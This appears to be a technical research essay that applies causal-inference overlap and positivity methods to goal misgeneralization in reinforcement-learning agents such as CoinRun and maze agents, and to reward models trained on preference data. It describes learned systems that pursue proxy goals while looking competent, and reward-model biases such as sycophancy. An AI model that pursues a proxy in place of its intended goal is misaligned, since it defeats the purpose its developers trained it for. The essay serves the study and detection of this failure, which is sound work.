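Suppose each CoinRun level has two destinations, one of which has the coin. The designers record each destination's height, the number of enemies nearby and the background colour, but not whether the destination is the end of the level. If the recorded features are unrelated to the coin's location, every destination gets a propensity score of 0.5 and the plot appears to show perfect overlap. A more flexible model revealed the lack of overlap in the day-and-night example, but no model can reveal it here because the designers didn't record the one feature that determines where the coin is.

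Listing a feature closely related to the proxy may not help either. Langosco and colleagues' agents passed through the end wall and kept going, so they were following a direction rather than the wall. A designer who suspected that the wall was the proxy could remove it from half the levels and build walls in the middle of others. The data would then contain coins without walls and walls without coins, so an overlap check on walls would pass, even though an agent that always ran right would still collect every coin.

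Causal inference has the same difficulty with confounders. In *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea*, Tjandra, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can't verify from observational data whether they have measured every common cause of treatment and outcome. They advise medical researchers to first draw a causal diagram with domain experts, and to find out where overlap is impossible by asking the people who assign the treatments. For CoinRun, that means asking whoever wrote the level generator.

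The training data for Tulu 3, an open language model, contained a correlation that few people would have thought to list. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined 10,000 of its fine-tuning examples with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, most of which people can label in words. Prompts with mathematics, lists or LaTeX (a typesetting language) tended to go with responses about hope, which contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The phrase came from a formatting instruction to the model that had generated the data. Tulu 3 learned it and also used it on some coding questions, especially ones that had several parts and involved a character. This verbal habit is harmless and isn't a goal, but it spread beyond the kind of prompt on which the model learned it.

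Even for well-studied systems, the usual lists of known biases are incomplete. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found familiar problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found new problems, with scores depending on the order of the answers and on styles typical of particular language models.

### Too many features

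Listing more features makes overlap harder to achieve. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) quantify this in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. They study strict overlap, which requires the propensity score g(X) to stay between η and 1 − η for some fixed η between 0 and 0.5. Many modern estimators need this stronger condition because their variance includes terms divided by g(X) and 1 − g(X).

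Strict overlap limits how well any classifier can tell the treated and untreated groups apart. The best possible classifier picks the likelier group for each case, so it is right with probability g(X) or 1 − g(X), whichever is larger. Neither can exceed 1 − η, so overall accuracy can't either. With η = 0.1, if a classifier is right 95% of the time on the whole population, strict overlap fails.

Overlap can fail even when a classifier predicts treatment with low accuracy. If a hospital treats all its severe patients and half its mild ones, with equal numbers of each, the best classifier is right 75% of the time, although there is no overlap among the severe patients.

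Strict overlap also limits how much the groups' average features can differ. We can work through the bound for two groups of equal size and η = 0.1:

1. By Bayes' rule, a combination of features x is g(x)/(1 − g(x)) times as common among treated cases as among untreated ones. This ratio must lie between 1/9 and 9.
2. The average of (ratio − 1)² over the untreated group, known as the chi-squared divergence, is then at most (1 − 1/9)(9 − 1) = 64/9, or about 7.1. For groups of equal size, the general formula is 1/(η(1 − η)) − 4.
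3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the straight-line distance between the two groups' lists of averages is at most √(64/9)·√λ, or 2.67√λ. Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, which is their variance in the direction where they vary most. If the features are independent within each group and each has variance 1, then λ = 1.
4. The limit of 2.67 applies to all the features together, however many there are. With p features, the average difference per feature is therefore at most 2.67/√p.

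| Independent features | Largest possible average difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 |
| 16 | 0.67 |
| 256 | 0.17 |
| 4,096 | 0.042 |

With 4,096 features, strict overlap at η = 0.1 limits the average standardised mean difference to 0.042, well below the usual imbalance threshold of 0.1. Suppose the features are independent and yes/no, and each is present in 51.25% of treated cases and 48.75% of untreated ones. Each has a standardised mean difference of 0.05, so all of them pass the usual test, and guessing the group from any one of them is right only 51.25% of the time. But the average difference is above the 0.042 limit, so strict overlap must fail. A classifier that counted how many features pointed each way would be right about 94.5% of the time.

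D'Amour and colleagues also show that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the groups can't exceed (1 − 2η)·|log(η/(1 − η))|, which is about 1.76 for η = 0.1. This bound doesn't grow with the number of features, so as the list gets longer, each feature must on average add less new information about the treatment.

The limit shrinks towards zero as features are added, unless they are so highly correlated that λ grows as fast as their number. If all 4,096 features were copies of one another, λ would be 4,096 and the limit would stay at 2.67, as for a single feature. If ten equally important factors accounted for all the features' variation, λ would be about 410 and the limit would be 0.84.

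This matters for checks on raw images, because even a 64 × 64 greyscale image has 4,096 pixels. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so the figure of 0.042 doesn't apply directly, and the true limit depends on how many underlying factors explain the images. A more basic problem is that the coin is visible in the pixels. A good classifier will find it in every image that shows it, so the propensity score is 0 or 1 everywhere, whether the designers always put the coin at the end or placed it at random.

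For a game like CoinRun, designers can hide the coin from the classifier and check whether the rest of the image predicts its location. They can also read the generator's code. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if the treatment depends on the features only through some summary of them, strict overlap in the summary guarantees strict overlap in all the features. A generator that places the coin at random, independently of the rest of the level, satisfies this as long as the features exclude the coin itself and anything added because of it.

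Embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text, are harder to edit this way. A quality such as politeness may be spread over many of the numbers, so hiding one of them would not remove it. A check on raw embeddings will therefore tend to find missing overlap whenever the text reveals the treatment. D'Amour and colleagues suggest looking for methods that change the features instead of dropping cases, so that they remove information about the treatment but keep whatever the analysis must adjust for.

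### Apparent violations in text

*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) develops such a method for questions like whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. The topic of an email may affect both its tone and the speed of the reply, so researchers need to adjust for the text. But the text also reveals the tone, so adjusting for all of it leaves no overlap.

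Gui and Veitch call this violation apparent, because part of the text reflects only the treatment and the analysis doesn't need it. They divide the relevant text into a part that depends only on tone, a part that depends only on other properties such as topic, and a part that depends on both. They discard the tone-only part and estimate the effect of changing tone while the rest stays fixed. Their identification theorem makes three assumptions:

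- The text, treatment and outcome have the causal structure just described, and the text contains all their common causes.
- There is overlap once the tone-only part is gone, so what remains doesn't completely determine the tone.
- Readers always perceive the tone that the writer intended.

The method doesn't require anyone to mark which words belong to which part. If two emails have the same expected outcome when polite and the same expected outcome when rude, their other differences can't distort the comparison. So the method replaces each text with two numbers, its expected outcomes with and without the treatment. A small language model learns to predict both. During training it also learns to predict the treatment, which helps it retain information about confounders. A second model then estimates the propensity score from the two numbers alone, and a standard estimator combines the outcome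 predictions with the propensity scores.

The researchers tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products. The treatment was a five-star review rather than a one- or two-star review, and they simulated the outcomes so that the true effect was known. Across eight settings, the average error ranged from 0.002 to 0.114, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 for a method that used only the outcome predictions. The simpler method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect at most 2% of the time. The new method's intervals contained it 57% to 87% of the time, still short of 95%. In real complaints to a US financial regulator, politeness appeared to make a timely reply less likely before adjustment and more likely after it.

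Text can also produce false violations of positivity when the treatment isn't part of the text, as in the simulation in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*. The paper calls these observational-level positivity violations. They occur when the estimated propensity score for some text falls outside the range from ε to 1 − ε, although the true score, given only the words that matter, lies inside it.

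The paper's method, CATR, learns a weight for each word or word fragment and predicts both treatment and outcome from the weighted text. Its training objective adds two penalties to the prediction error. One favours concentrating the weight on a few words. The other penalizes related errors in predicting treatment and outcome, since these suggest the selection has missed a common cause. Unrelated errors don't prove the selection is adequate. The method assumes that some subset of the words captures all the confounding, that overlap holds given those words, and that the remaining variation in the outcome is independent noise.

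The researchers simulated treatments and outcomes from the intensive-care notes of patients with sepsis. With CATR, 10.7% of the propensity scores fell outside the range 0.03 to 0.97, compared with 28.9% and 31.0% for two earlier methods. A third earlier method, DIVA, had only 1.5% outside the range, but its weighted estimates of the treatment effect were less accurate than CATR's.

Better overlap is therefore not enough to show that a reduced representation is good. Two further tests in the same paper support this:

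- When the researchers made the penalty on related errors ten times larger, the effective sample size rose from 40% to 57% of its ideal value. But the average error of their main estimator rose from 0.25 to 1.22, probably because the selection had lost information it needed.
- When the confounding was spread over the whole note, selecting words improved the effective sample size but made the effect estimates worse than using the full text.

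A representation that discards everything will always show perfect overlap.

### What these methods would need from an alignment team

Both methods require a named treatment whose presence researchers can record, such as a coin or a five-star rating. Designers may want honesty, but they can't always tell from a text whether it is honest. Gui and Veitch's third assumption would fail for an answer written to deceive, because the method depends on readers perceiving what the writer intended.

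The methods also require specifying what information to keep, and causal inference and alignment have different aims in choosing it. In a constructed example based on CoinRun, not a published result, the coin is the treatment and reward is the outcome. The simplest fit to the original training levels predicts 10 with the coin and 0 without it for every place. Gui and Veitch's method would then reduce every image to the same two numbers. The propensity score based on those numbers would be the same everywhere, so overlap would look complete.

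The method would estimate the coin's effect as 10, which happens to be correct. If the game had rewarded reaching the right-hand end instead, the training data and the estimate would have been the same. The result depends on the assumption that overlap holds once the coin-only part of the image is removed. That depends on whether the end of the level belongs to the remaining part, which these data can't settle.

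Someone estimating an effect can reasonably discard a feature that has no influence on the outcome. But a proxy goal, such as reaching the end of the level, is often such a feature. An alignment team would therefore need a representation that keeps the intended goal and everything else the learner might plausibly pursue, and drops the rest. Deciding what a learner might pursue requires some knowledge of its inductive bias as well as the data. Checking latent positivity in preference data has the same difficulty.

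### Lists from people and language models

People can write useful lists of possible proxies in advance. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested preference models for biases chosen beforehand and found that they were large. The models favoured structured responses 89.5% of the time. But such a list includes only what its writers have thought of. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting reward models, also starts from predefined attributes.

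Language models can also propose candidates, and *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) provides one of the more direct tests of how good those candidates are. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. The method then removes duplicates, tests whether each pattern is associated with a label, and repeats the test on held-out data. These steps need no trained classifier, so developers could run them before training. A later step edits each pattern out of a text while preserving the meaning and measures whether a trained classifier's prediction changes.

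The method selected ten patterns in MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The patterns included known shortcuts such as shared words and negation. The later step confirmed that a classifier based on the language model BERT relied on nine of the ten, and one based on RoBERTa relied on six. One pattern was very strongly associated with its label (an odds ratio of 10), but neither classifier relied on it. So even a correct list of correlations overstates how many shortcuts a particular learner will use.

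A dataset of online comments provides a rough check on how complete such lists are. People annotated the comments for mentions of eight identity groups, which are a known shortcut for classifiers that detect toxic comments. The method found six of the eight groups without access to the annotations, but missed "male" and "female". A simpler method based on the ten words most associated with the labels found none, because all ten were insults. The result is encouraging, but these datasets are heavily studied, and the language model's training data may have included descriptions of their flaws.

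Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their patterns can't express shortcuts based on meaning, topic or style. On one part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, none of 95 candidates passed the tests. They couldn't tell whether that part had no shortcuts or only ones their patterns couldn't describe.

Their method also has an optional filter that could discard the most dangerous proxies. It removes any pattern that appears in nearly all the examples with a given label, on the grounds that the pattern is probably part of the label's definition. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so the filter would remove the proxy. With the filter off, the list would include both the proxy and the patterns that define the task, and a person would have to separate them.

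Sparse autoencoders offer much longer lists of candidate proxies. Jiang and colleagues used one with 61,521 labelled features and looked for pairs of features that often occurred together but had unrelated meanings. They planted ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder recovered the planted correlations. A language model asked to list unexpected correlations in the same texts found them only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts.

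But a list this long brings back the problem of too many features. The 61,521 features form about 1.9 billion pairs, so a test with a false-alarm rate of one in a million would flag about 1,900 pairs by chance even if none were related. Jiang and colleagues expect a person to look through the top-ranked pairs and decide which matter.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, apply sparse autoencoders to preference data and keep the list of features short. They separate the preferences that a dataset can measure from the ones that its annotators express. Identifying the measurable preferences is close to an overlap check, since a dataset can't be used to measure a preference about tone if the two responses never differ in tone. The method also showed that users of LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of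 toxic content, which is a preference developers might not have listed. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% with no loss of general performance.

An earlier paper on the same approach, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. This suggests that a short list can cover most of what people's choices depend on, but it doesn't show that the list would include a rare feature that a system might later pursue.

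Other tools get their candidate proxies from a trained system. *RewardExplainer* (2026), for example, proposes biases by examining 50 pairs of responses that a reward model has scored. That can help developers repair a reward model, but it comes too late to warn them about the training data. None of these studies tested whether a list written before training would have included the proxy in a known case of goal misgeneralization.

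### Detecting a proxy without naming it

A test can sometimes show that a proxy exists without identifying it. In datasets of sentence pairs like MNLI, the correct label depends on how the two sentences relate, so a classifier that gets only the second sentence should do no better than guessing. If it does better, something in that sentence predicts the label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses this test to confirm that a shortcut is present, but relies on a separate analysis of word pairs to identify it.

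The sentence-pair test could be extended to CoinRun by training an agent on levels where the coin is invisible but still gives the reward, though this is not a published result. In the original levels, the agent could learn to run right and would collect the coin every time. Its success would show that some proxy fits the training data, and watching it would suggest which one. If it failed in 2% of levels, the distinguishing share for the rule it was following would be roughly 2%. The designers would also have to check how directly the agent reached the coin, because an agent that searched the whole level would find the coin without following any proxy.

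The test requires an extra training run, and it finds only proxies that this learner can discover. The designers don't have to list proxies in advance, but they have to remove every sign of the intended goal from what the agent observes. This is easy for a coin, but with a goal such as honesty there may be no set of words to delete.

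## How much overlap is enough

Once designers have named a proxy, they can estimate the share of training situations in which pursuing it would lead to different behaviour from pursuing the intended goal. If that share is zero, as in the original CoinRun levels, reward can't favour either goal. But many training sets will contain at least a few such situations. For those training sets, an overlap check is useful only if a low share predicts which agents will go wrong.

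### Near-optimal agents with the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels by comparing two returns. Let V(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ under the intended goal, and let Ṽ(π; θ) be its expected return under the proxy goal. Return here means total reward, with later rewards counting for slightly less. A level θ is non-distinguishing if

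argmax Ṽ(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V(π; θ).

Here argmax means the set of policies with the highest return. The level is C-distinguishing if some policy in the left-hand set falls more than C short on the intended goal. If C is above zero, some levels can fit neither definition, because pursuing the proxy there loses some return on the intended goal, but never more than C.

Training always stops after a finite time, so the researchers model its result as any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. As before, α is the share of distinguishing levels in training and β is the share in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. Their Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, some policy is within ε of the best in training but pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short on the intended goal.

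The proof constructs such a policy, using the assumption that a policy can observe which level it is in:

1. In each distinguishing level, it follows a policy that is best for the proxy and more than C short on the intended goal. The definition guarantees that one exists.
2. In every other level, it follows any policy that is best for the proxy. By definition, this is also best for the intended goal.
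3. In training, it therefore loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Its average loss is at most α, which is no more than ε.
4. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

Friedl and colleagues' result covers goals that training never separates. Theorem 1 extends the concern to goals that training separates only occasionally. Like their result, it shows only that misgeneralization is possible, and by design it leaves out the learner's inductive bias.

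The theorem also doesn't cover cases where α is greater than ε, but a small extension does. Let L be the average return that an agent loses in a distinguishing level by pursuing the proxy. Its average training loss is then αL, so it counts as near-optimal whenever αL ≤ ε. If L is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, this holds even when 10% of training levels are distinguishing.

L can be very small in the corner maze, where a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in the top-left corner. Reaching the cheese earns 1 point, and each step of delay multiplies this by 0.999. A mouse that visits the corner first and reaches the cheese ten steps late loses about 1% of its return. This mouse would be within a tolerance of 0.01 even if the cheese were outside the corner in every training level.

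### Thresholds in games

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with randomly placed coins in different shares of the training levels. When 2% of levels had random coins, the agents misgeneralized much less often, and larger shares reduced the problem further. The share of levels that distinguished getting the coin from reaching the end was probably a little below 2%, because some random coins lie on the agent's route to the end. The researchers did not try any share between 0 and 2%.

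Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested much smaller shares, from 0.001% to 10%, in three grid-world games. The first was the corner maze. The second was the dish maze, where the cheese usually lies on a dish and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. The agents trained on fresh levels drawn from a fixed mix, which is the standard method. The paper also tests methods that choose levels based on regret.

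With standard training, agents misgeneralized in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests until α reached about 10%. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization, although the two mazes were very similar and the researchers used the same type of network and the same algorithm in both. Below these thresholds, the agents still reached the corner or the dish, or carried surplus keys, so they had kept their skills but were pursuing the wrong goal.

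The amount of overlap needed can also vary within a single game. The agents see the dish maze as a stack of yes/no grids. In the main experiment, six grids marked the position of the dish and only one marked the cheese. With one grid for each, standard training was fairly robust even at small values of α. Adding more copies of the dish grid made standard training much more likely to fail. The levels, rewards and α stayed the same throughout, so any overlap statistic based on the positions of the cheese and the dish would have stayed the same too.

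Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that agents can keep using a proxy even when overlap looks good. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner of a maze and varied the region's size. Agents generalized better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. If the region is two cells across and the cheese is equally likely to be in any of its four cells, the cheese is outside the exact corner in three levels out of four, which looks like plenty of overlap. But heading for the corner still usually brings the agent close to the cheese, so L is probably small.

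Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a related test in which the distinguishing levels had the cheese only within a certain distance of the corner. They evaluated the agents on mazes with the cheese anywhere. Standard training did poorly for every region size they tried.

### A gradual decline in reward models

Preference data show a different pattern. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI answers scored from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following and used it to label pairs of answers. They built four training sets of 15,000 pairs each, which differed in how strongly the gap in truthfulness between two answers correlated with the gap in instruction-following.

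The researchers trained the reward models on only the text and the labels, then tested them on new pairs with the same correlation as in training and on shifted pairs in which the more truthful answer always followed instructions less well. The table also gives the share of training pairs in which the more truthful answer follows instructions less well. The paper's formula for this share is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation, and it assumes that the gaps are normally distributed.

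| Training correlation | Pairs in which the qualities disagree | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on shifted data fell by about 2 points at each step, with no sign of a threshold. Accuracy on familiar data fell by only 1.7 points in total, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed most of the drop. Some of the gap between the two tests isn't due to overlap, since accuracy was already 4.8 points lower on the shifted pairs when the correlation was 0. But the gap grew to 9.8 points when the correlation reached 0.9.

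In UltraFeedback as a whole, the two qualities have a correlation of 0.63. A developer who used the dataset unchanged would therefore be well into this decline, even though every combination of them may be present.

### Variance and tolerance

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the decline to variance. When few pairs separate truthfulness from instruction-following, the estimate of how much each one matters becomes imprecise, and a few unusual pairs can shift it a lot. More data fixes this problem, though it may take a lot. In the simplified CoinRun table, the effective fraction of the sample was 4α(1 − α), which is about 0.04 when α is 1%. Matching the precision of a balanced dataset would then take about 25 times as many cases, or about 250 times as many when α is 0.1%.

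Theorem 1 points to a different mechanism, which depends on the tolerance of training. The average loss per level from pursuing the proxy, αL, does not depend on the number of training levels. If α is 0.1% and L is 1, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses an average of 0.001 per level. If training typically stops 0.01 short of the best return, this loss is well within the tolerance, and even unlimited data may not help. The contrast between variance and tolerance is an inference from the theorem, not a published result.

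In the corner maze with α at 1%, agents still went to the corner after at least 15,000 training episodes with the cheese elsewhere. Each agent trained for 200 million steps in episodes of at most 128 steps, so it played at least 1.5 million episodes, and 1% of these had the cheese away from the corner. A statistician who knew the two candidate goals could tell them apart from one such episode, because the rewards contain no noise.

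The tolerance can change with longer training. In the dish maze, agents trained with α at 0.1% gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued past 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, since longer training should reduce ε. But at lower values of α, extra training brought diminishing returns, even after 1.5 billion steps.

Rare cases can also gain influence during training. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to tell whether the sum of five whole numbers was odd or even. In most training examples, a network could get the right answer with a shortcut, checking only whether the largest number was odd or even. The shortcut gave the wrong answer in the rest, which were the counter-examples. A run succeeded if the network got all 2,048 counter-examples in a test set right in at least one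 check.

| Share of counter-examples in training | Successful runs, one layer and one attention head | Successful runs, two layers and two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| 30% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 50% | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The researchers propose that a network trained with 10% counter-examples quickly learns the shortcut and gets the common examples almost perfectly right, so those examples stop producing much of a training signal. By the end of training, the counter-examples produced about 17 times as much signal as the common examples in the larger network, which could use that signal to learn the true rule. In the one-layer, one-head network the ratio was about 9, but the network kept using the shortcut. Chou and Hoang describe this evidence as correlational.

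In the bottom row, with 50% counter-examples, the shortcut predicts nothing, so a failure means that the network didn't learn the rule, not that it relied on the shortcut. The larger network's poor result there is therefore not evidence that balanced data causes misgeneralization. In an easier version, with numbers from 0 to 10, the same network succeeded in every run on balanced data.

The UltraFeedback experiment can't separate variance from tolerance, because all four training sets were the same size. The researchers also kept whichever version of each reward model was most accurate on validation data with the same correlation as in training. At a correlation of 0.9, pairs in which the two qualities disagree make up only about 14% of that data, so this step would tolerate many errors on them however large the dataset was. Adding more pairs while keeping the correlation at 0.9 would help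 settle the question. If variance is the problem, accuracy on shifted data should rise towards 64.5%, whereas tolerance would make it level off sooner.

### Fixed cut-offs

In causal inference, a minimum propensity of 0.1 stops any inverse-probability weight from exceeding 10, which limits the variance of the estimate. This gives no reason to expect a learner to follow the intended goal when α is above 0.1, or the proxy when α is below 0.1. The table applies the cut-off to published results, with α as the lower propensity, as in the simplified CoinRun table. For the transformers, α is the share of counter-examples.

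| Training set | α | Warning at a cut-off of 0.1? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, some coins placed at random | At most 2% | Yes | Much less misgeneralization than with none |
| Dish maze | 1% | Yes | Agents pursued the cheese |
| Corner maze | 1% | Yes | Agents pursued the corner |
| Keys and Chests | 1% | Yes | Agents collected too many keys |
| Odd or even sums, one layer and one head | 30% | No | 28 of 30 runs failed |
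| Odd or even sums, two layers and two heads | 30% | No | 17 of 30 runs failed |

The dish maze and the corner maze have the same α but opposite outcomes, so any cut-off on α will misclassify one of them. Classifying both correctly requires further information, such as how prominent the proxy is in the agent's observations.

Adjusting the cut-off for the size of the network would not be reliable either. Chou and Hoang also tried a harder task, in which the network had to give the remainder when the sum is divided by 3. The shortcut was to give the remainder when the largest number is divided by 3. On this task, a one-layer network succeeded in 15 of 30 runs in its best setting, while no two-layer network succeeded in more than 8.

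These results still support the weaker claim that, within a single task and learner, a lower distinguishing share is usually a bad sign. In all three of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' games, and in CoinRun, agents trained the standard way did worse when α was very low than when it was high enough. Developers would need an early warning score to rank training sets from different tasks by risk, and whether a score can do that is a harder question.

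### A fair test of the warning

No published study has measured how often an overlap warning is right. A fair test would need many training sets, a score fixed in advance, and a count of both false alarms and misses.

The training sets should cover the whole range of α, with most of them between 0 and 10%, where the results above disagree. If half the sets had no distinguishing situations and the other half had perfect balance, almost any score would look good. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares training data at two levels, 10% and 90% spurious examples, which can show that the share matters but can't locate a threshold.

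The sets should also vary how easily the learner can detect the proxy, independently of how often the proxy and the goal differ in training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) offers a useful template. Its tasks use short additions to a prompt to create examples with only the true feature, only the spurious one, both, or neither, so researchers can fill the four cells of an overlap table in any proportion. In some tasks, one of the features is practically impossible for the model to extract.

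Before training anything, the researchers would publish the list of features, the formula for the score and the cut-off for a warning. The people who write the list should not know which proxy the tests will use. Otherwise the study would measure only how well the score works after someone has found the problem.

Researchers would then train several types of learner on each training set, with several random seeds, and test them on distinguishing levels, where the two goals conflict. A run would count as misgeneralization only if the agent did well on ordinary levels and pursued the proxy goal successfully on distinguishing ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used both measurements to rule out a loss of skill.

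Suppose that 30 out of 100 training sets lead to misgeneralization, and that the check gives these results:

| | Agents misgeneralized | Agents did not |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 24 | 16 (false alarms) |
| No warning | 6 (misses) | 54 |

The check misses 20% of the failures and gives a false alarm for 23% of the safe sets. Its warnings are correct 60% of the time, twice the 30% base rate of failure. That would be useful but uncertain, because with only 30 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 10% to 37%.

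The researchers should hold back whole families of tasks for testing, not just individual training sets. A cut-off of 5% would fit the corner maze and Keys and Chests well, but it would give a false alarm for the dish maze at 1%. A random split that put levels from all three games in both the fitting and test sets would hide this weakness. The overlap score should also have to beat simpler forecasts, such as one that warns only when α is zero and one based only on the learner's known biases. If adding the overlap score to the learner-based forecast doesn't improve it, developers don't need the check.

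A small first test could use the results Brown and Young have published for their 298 maze agents. Some of the pipelines included an unrewarded distractor. If the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a blue cross, for example, training gives the agent some reason to prefer red things over crosses. Researchers could score each pipeline for how well it separates colour from shape, then check whether the score predicts how the agent chooses between the two. Because the agents all trained in one type of maze, the test would provide little evidence about other tasks.

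A larger study would not take very much computing time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that a standard training run in either of their mazes took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed, 100 training sets with five seeds each would take about 330 processor hours, compared with the 1,200 they used for their main experiments.

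## Trimming, reweighting and adding data

Statisticians who find poor overlap usually drop the cases that have no good counterparts, change how much each case counts, or collect more data. They developed these remedies to get trustworthy estimates. But a developer whose training set has poor overlap needs a system that behaves well, including in situations that a statistician could leave out of the study.

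### Trimming

Trimming drops cases whose propensity score is too close to 0 or 1. Researchers chose the cut-offs informally until *Moving the Goalposts* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2006) showed which cases to drop to get the most precise estimate. The published version, *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (2009), gives a rule of thumb, which is to discard every case with a score below 0.1 or above 0.9.

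Dropping data can make an estimate more precise because some cases add far more noise than information. If outcomes are equally variable everywhere, the variance of the estimated average effect is proportional to the average of 1/(g(1 − g)) divided by the number of cases, where g is the propensity score. The expression 1/(g(1 − g)) is 4 when g is 0.5 and about 101 when g is 0.01, so if half the patients have each score, it averages 52.5. Keeping only the patients with a score of 0.5 lowers the average to 4. Halving the sample doubles the variance, so the trimmed estimate has a relative variance of 8, compared with 52.5 for the full sample.

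However, trimming changes the estimand, the quantity a study estimates. The result now applies only to patients who could plausibly have received either treatment. When Crump and colleagues applied their method to the job-training data, it kept 312 of 2,675 people.

Trimming is often reasonable in medicine. Matsouaka and Zhou (2020), in *Causal inference in absence of positivity*, give the example of a breastfeeding study that includes women who cannot breastfeed for medical reasons. The effect of breastfeeding on their infants is irrelevant, so leaving these women out loses nothing. But Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) point out that the cases left after trimming may not represent the population that policymakers care about.

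Trimming is riskier if researchers still want to estimate the effect for the whole population. Many studies use doubly robust estimators, which combine a propensity model with an outcome model and need only one of the two to be correct. Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap*, show that trimming removes this protection. In their simulations with a correct propensity model and a wrong outcome model, 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 94% of the time without trimming, but only 34% with a cut-off of 0.1. Their estimator restores coverage to about 95% by fitting a smooth curve to estimate what the dropped cases would have contributed. This works when propensity scores approach 0 or 1 gradually, but the simplified CoinRun table has only two different scores, which are too few to fit such a curve.

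In that table, when the distinguishing share is 2%, every score falls outside the window of 0.1 to 0.9, so trimming deletes all 20,000 destinations. These include the 400 in levels where the coin is away from the end, which were the only evidence against the proxy goal. A window of 0.01 to 0.99 would keep every destination.

Trimming helps more when overlap is good in one part of the training set and missing in another. Suppose 9,000 levels are castles, where the coin is always at the right-hand end, and 1,000 are forests, where it is equally likely to be at either destination. The coin is away from the end in 500 of the 10,000 levels, so α is 5%. If the designers include the setting among the features, trimming removes every castle and keeps every forest, and α rises to 50%. (This example, like the other CoinRun calculations here, is constructed, not a published result.) An agent trained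 on the forests alone has a much stronger incentive to pursue the coin.

But that agent has never been in a castle. An analyst with the same data could limit a finding to forests, but the agent will still act when it meets a castle, and we can't tell from the trimmed data whether it would look for the coin there too. So trimming helps a deployed system only if the system abstains or defers to a person whenever it is outside the retained region.

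Crump and colleagues note that observed features define the retained group, so anyone can check whether a new individual belongs to it. Developers could use the same rule as a gate that lets the agent act in forests and calls for help in castles. The gate would rely on the same features as the original check, so it would miss any danger those features don't capture. In the original CoinRun levels, it would stop the agent everywhere, because trimming removes every level.

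Goal misgeneralization also differs from medicine in which cases are missing. Doctors can often ignore a missing combination because no patient will ever need it, but in goal misgeneralization the missing combinations matter because they may turn up in deployment.

### Reweighting

Overlap weights avoid the choice of a cut-off by weighting each case by its probability of having been in the other group. Cases of a given kind count for less in total as their score approaches 0 or 1. Crump and colleagues show that, if outcomes are equally variable everywhere, the average effect under this weighting can be estimated more precisely than under any other. Like trimming, overlap weighting changes the estimand, but more smoothly. Matsouaka and Zhou describe the target as patients in clinical equipoise, meaning that doctors are uncertain which treatment is better for them.

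In the CoinRun table, we call a destination matching if it has both the coin and the right-hand end, or neither, and conflicting if it has only one. When α is 2%, there are 49 matching destinations for every conflicting one, but each conflicting destination has 49 times the overlap weight of a matching one, so both kinds have the same total weight. The next table compares overlap weighting with other methods, including truncation, which Liu and colleagues describe in their tutorial on weighting. Truncation keeps every case but replaces extreme scores with the nearest cut-off before calculating inverse-probability weights.

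| Method | Conflicting share of total weight, α = 2% | Conflicting share of total weight, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 2% | 0% |
| Inverse-probability weights | 50% | 0% |
| Truncation at 0.1 and 0.9 | 16% | 0% |
| Overlap weights | 50% | All weights are zero |
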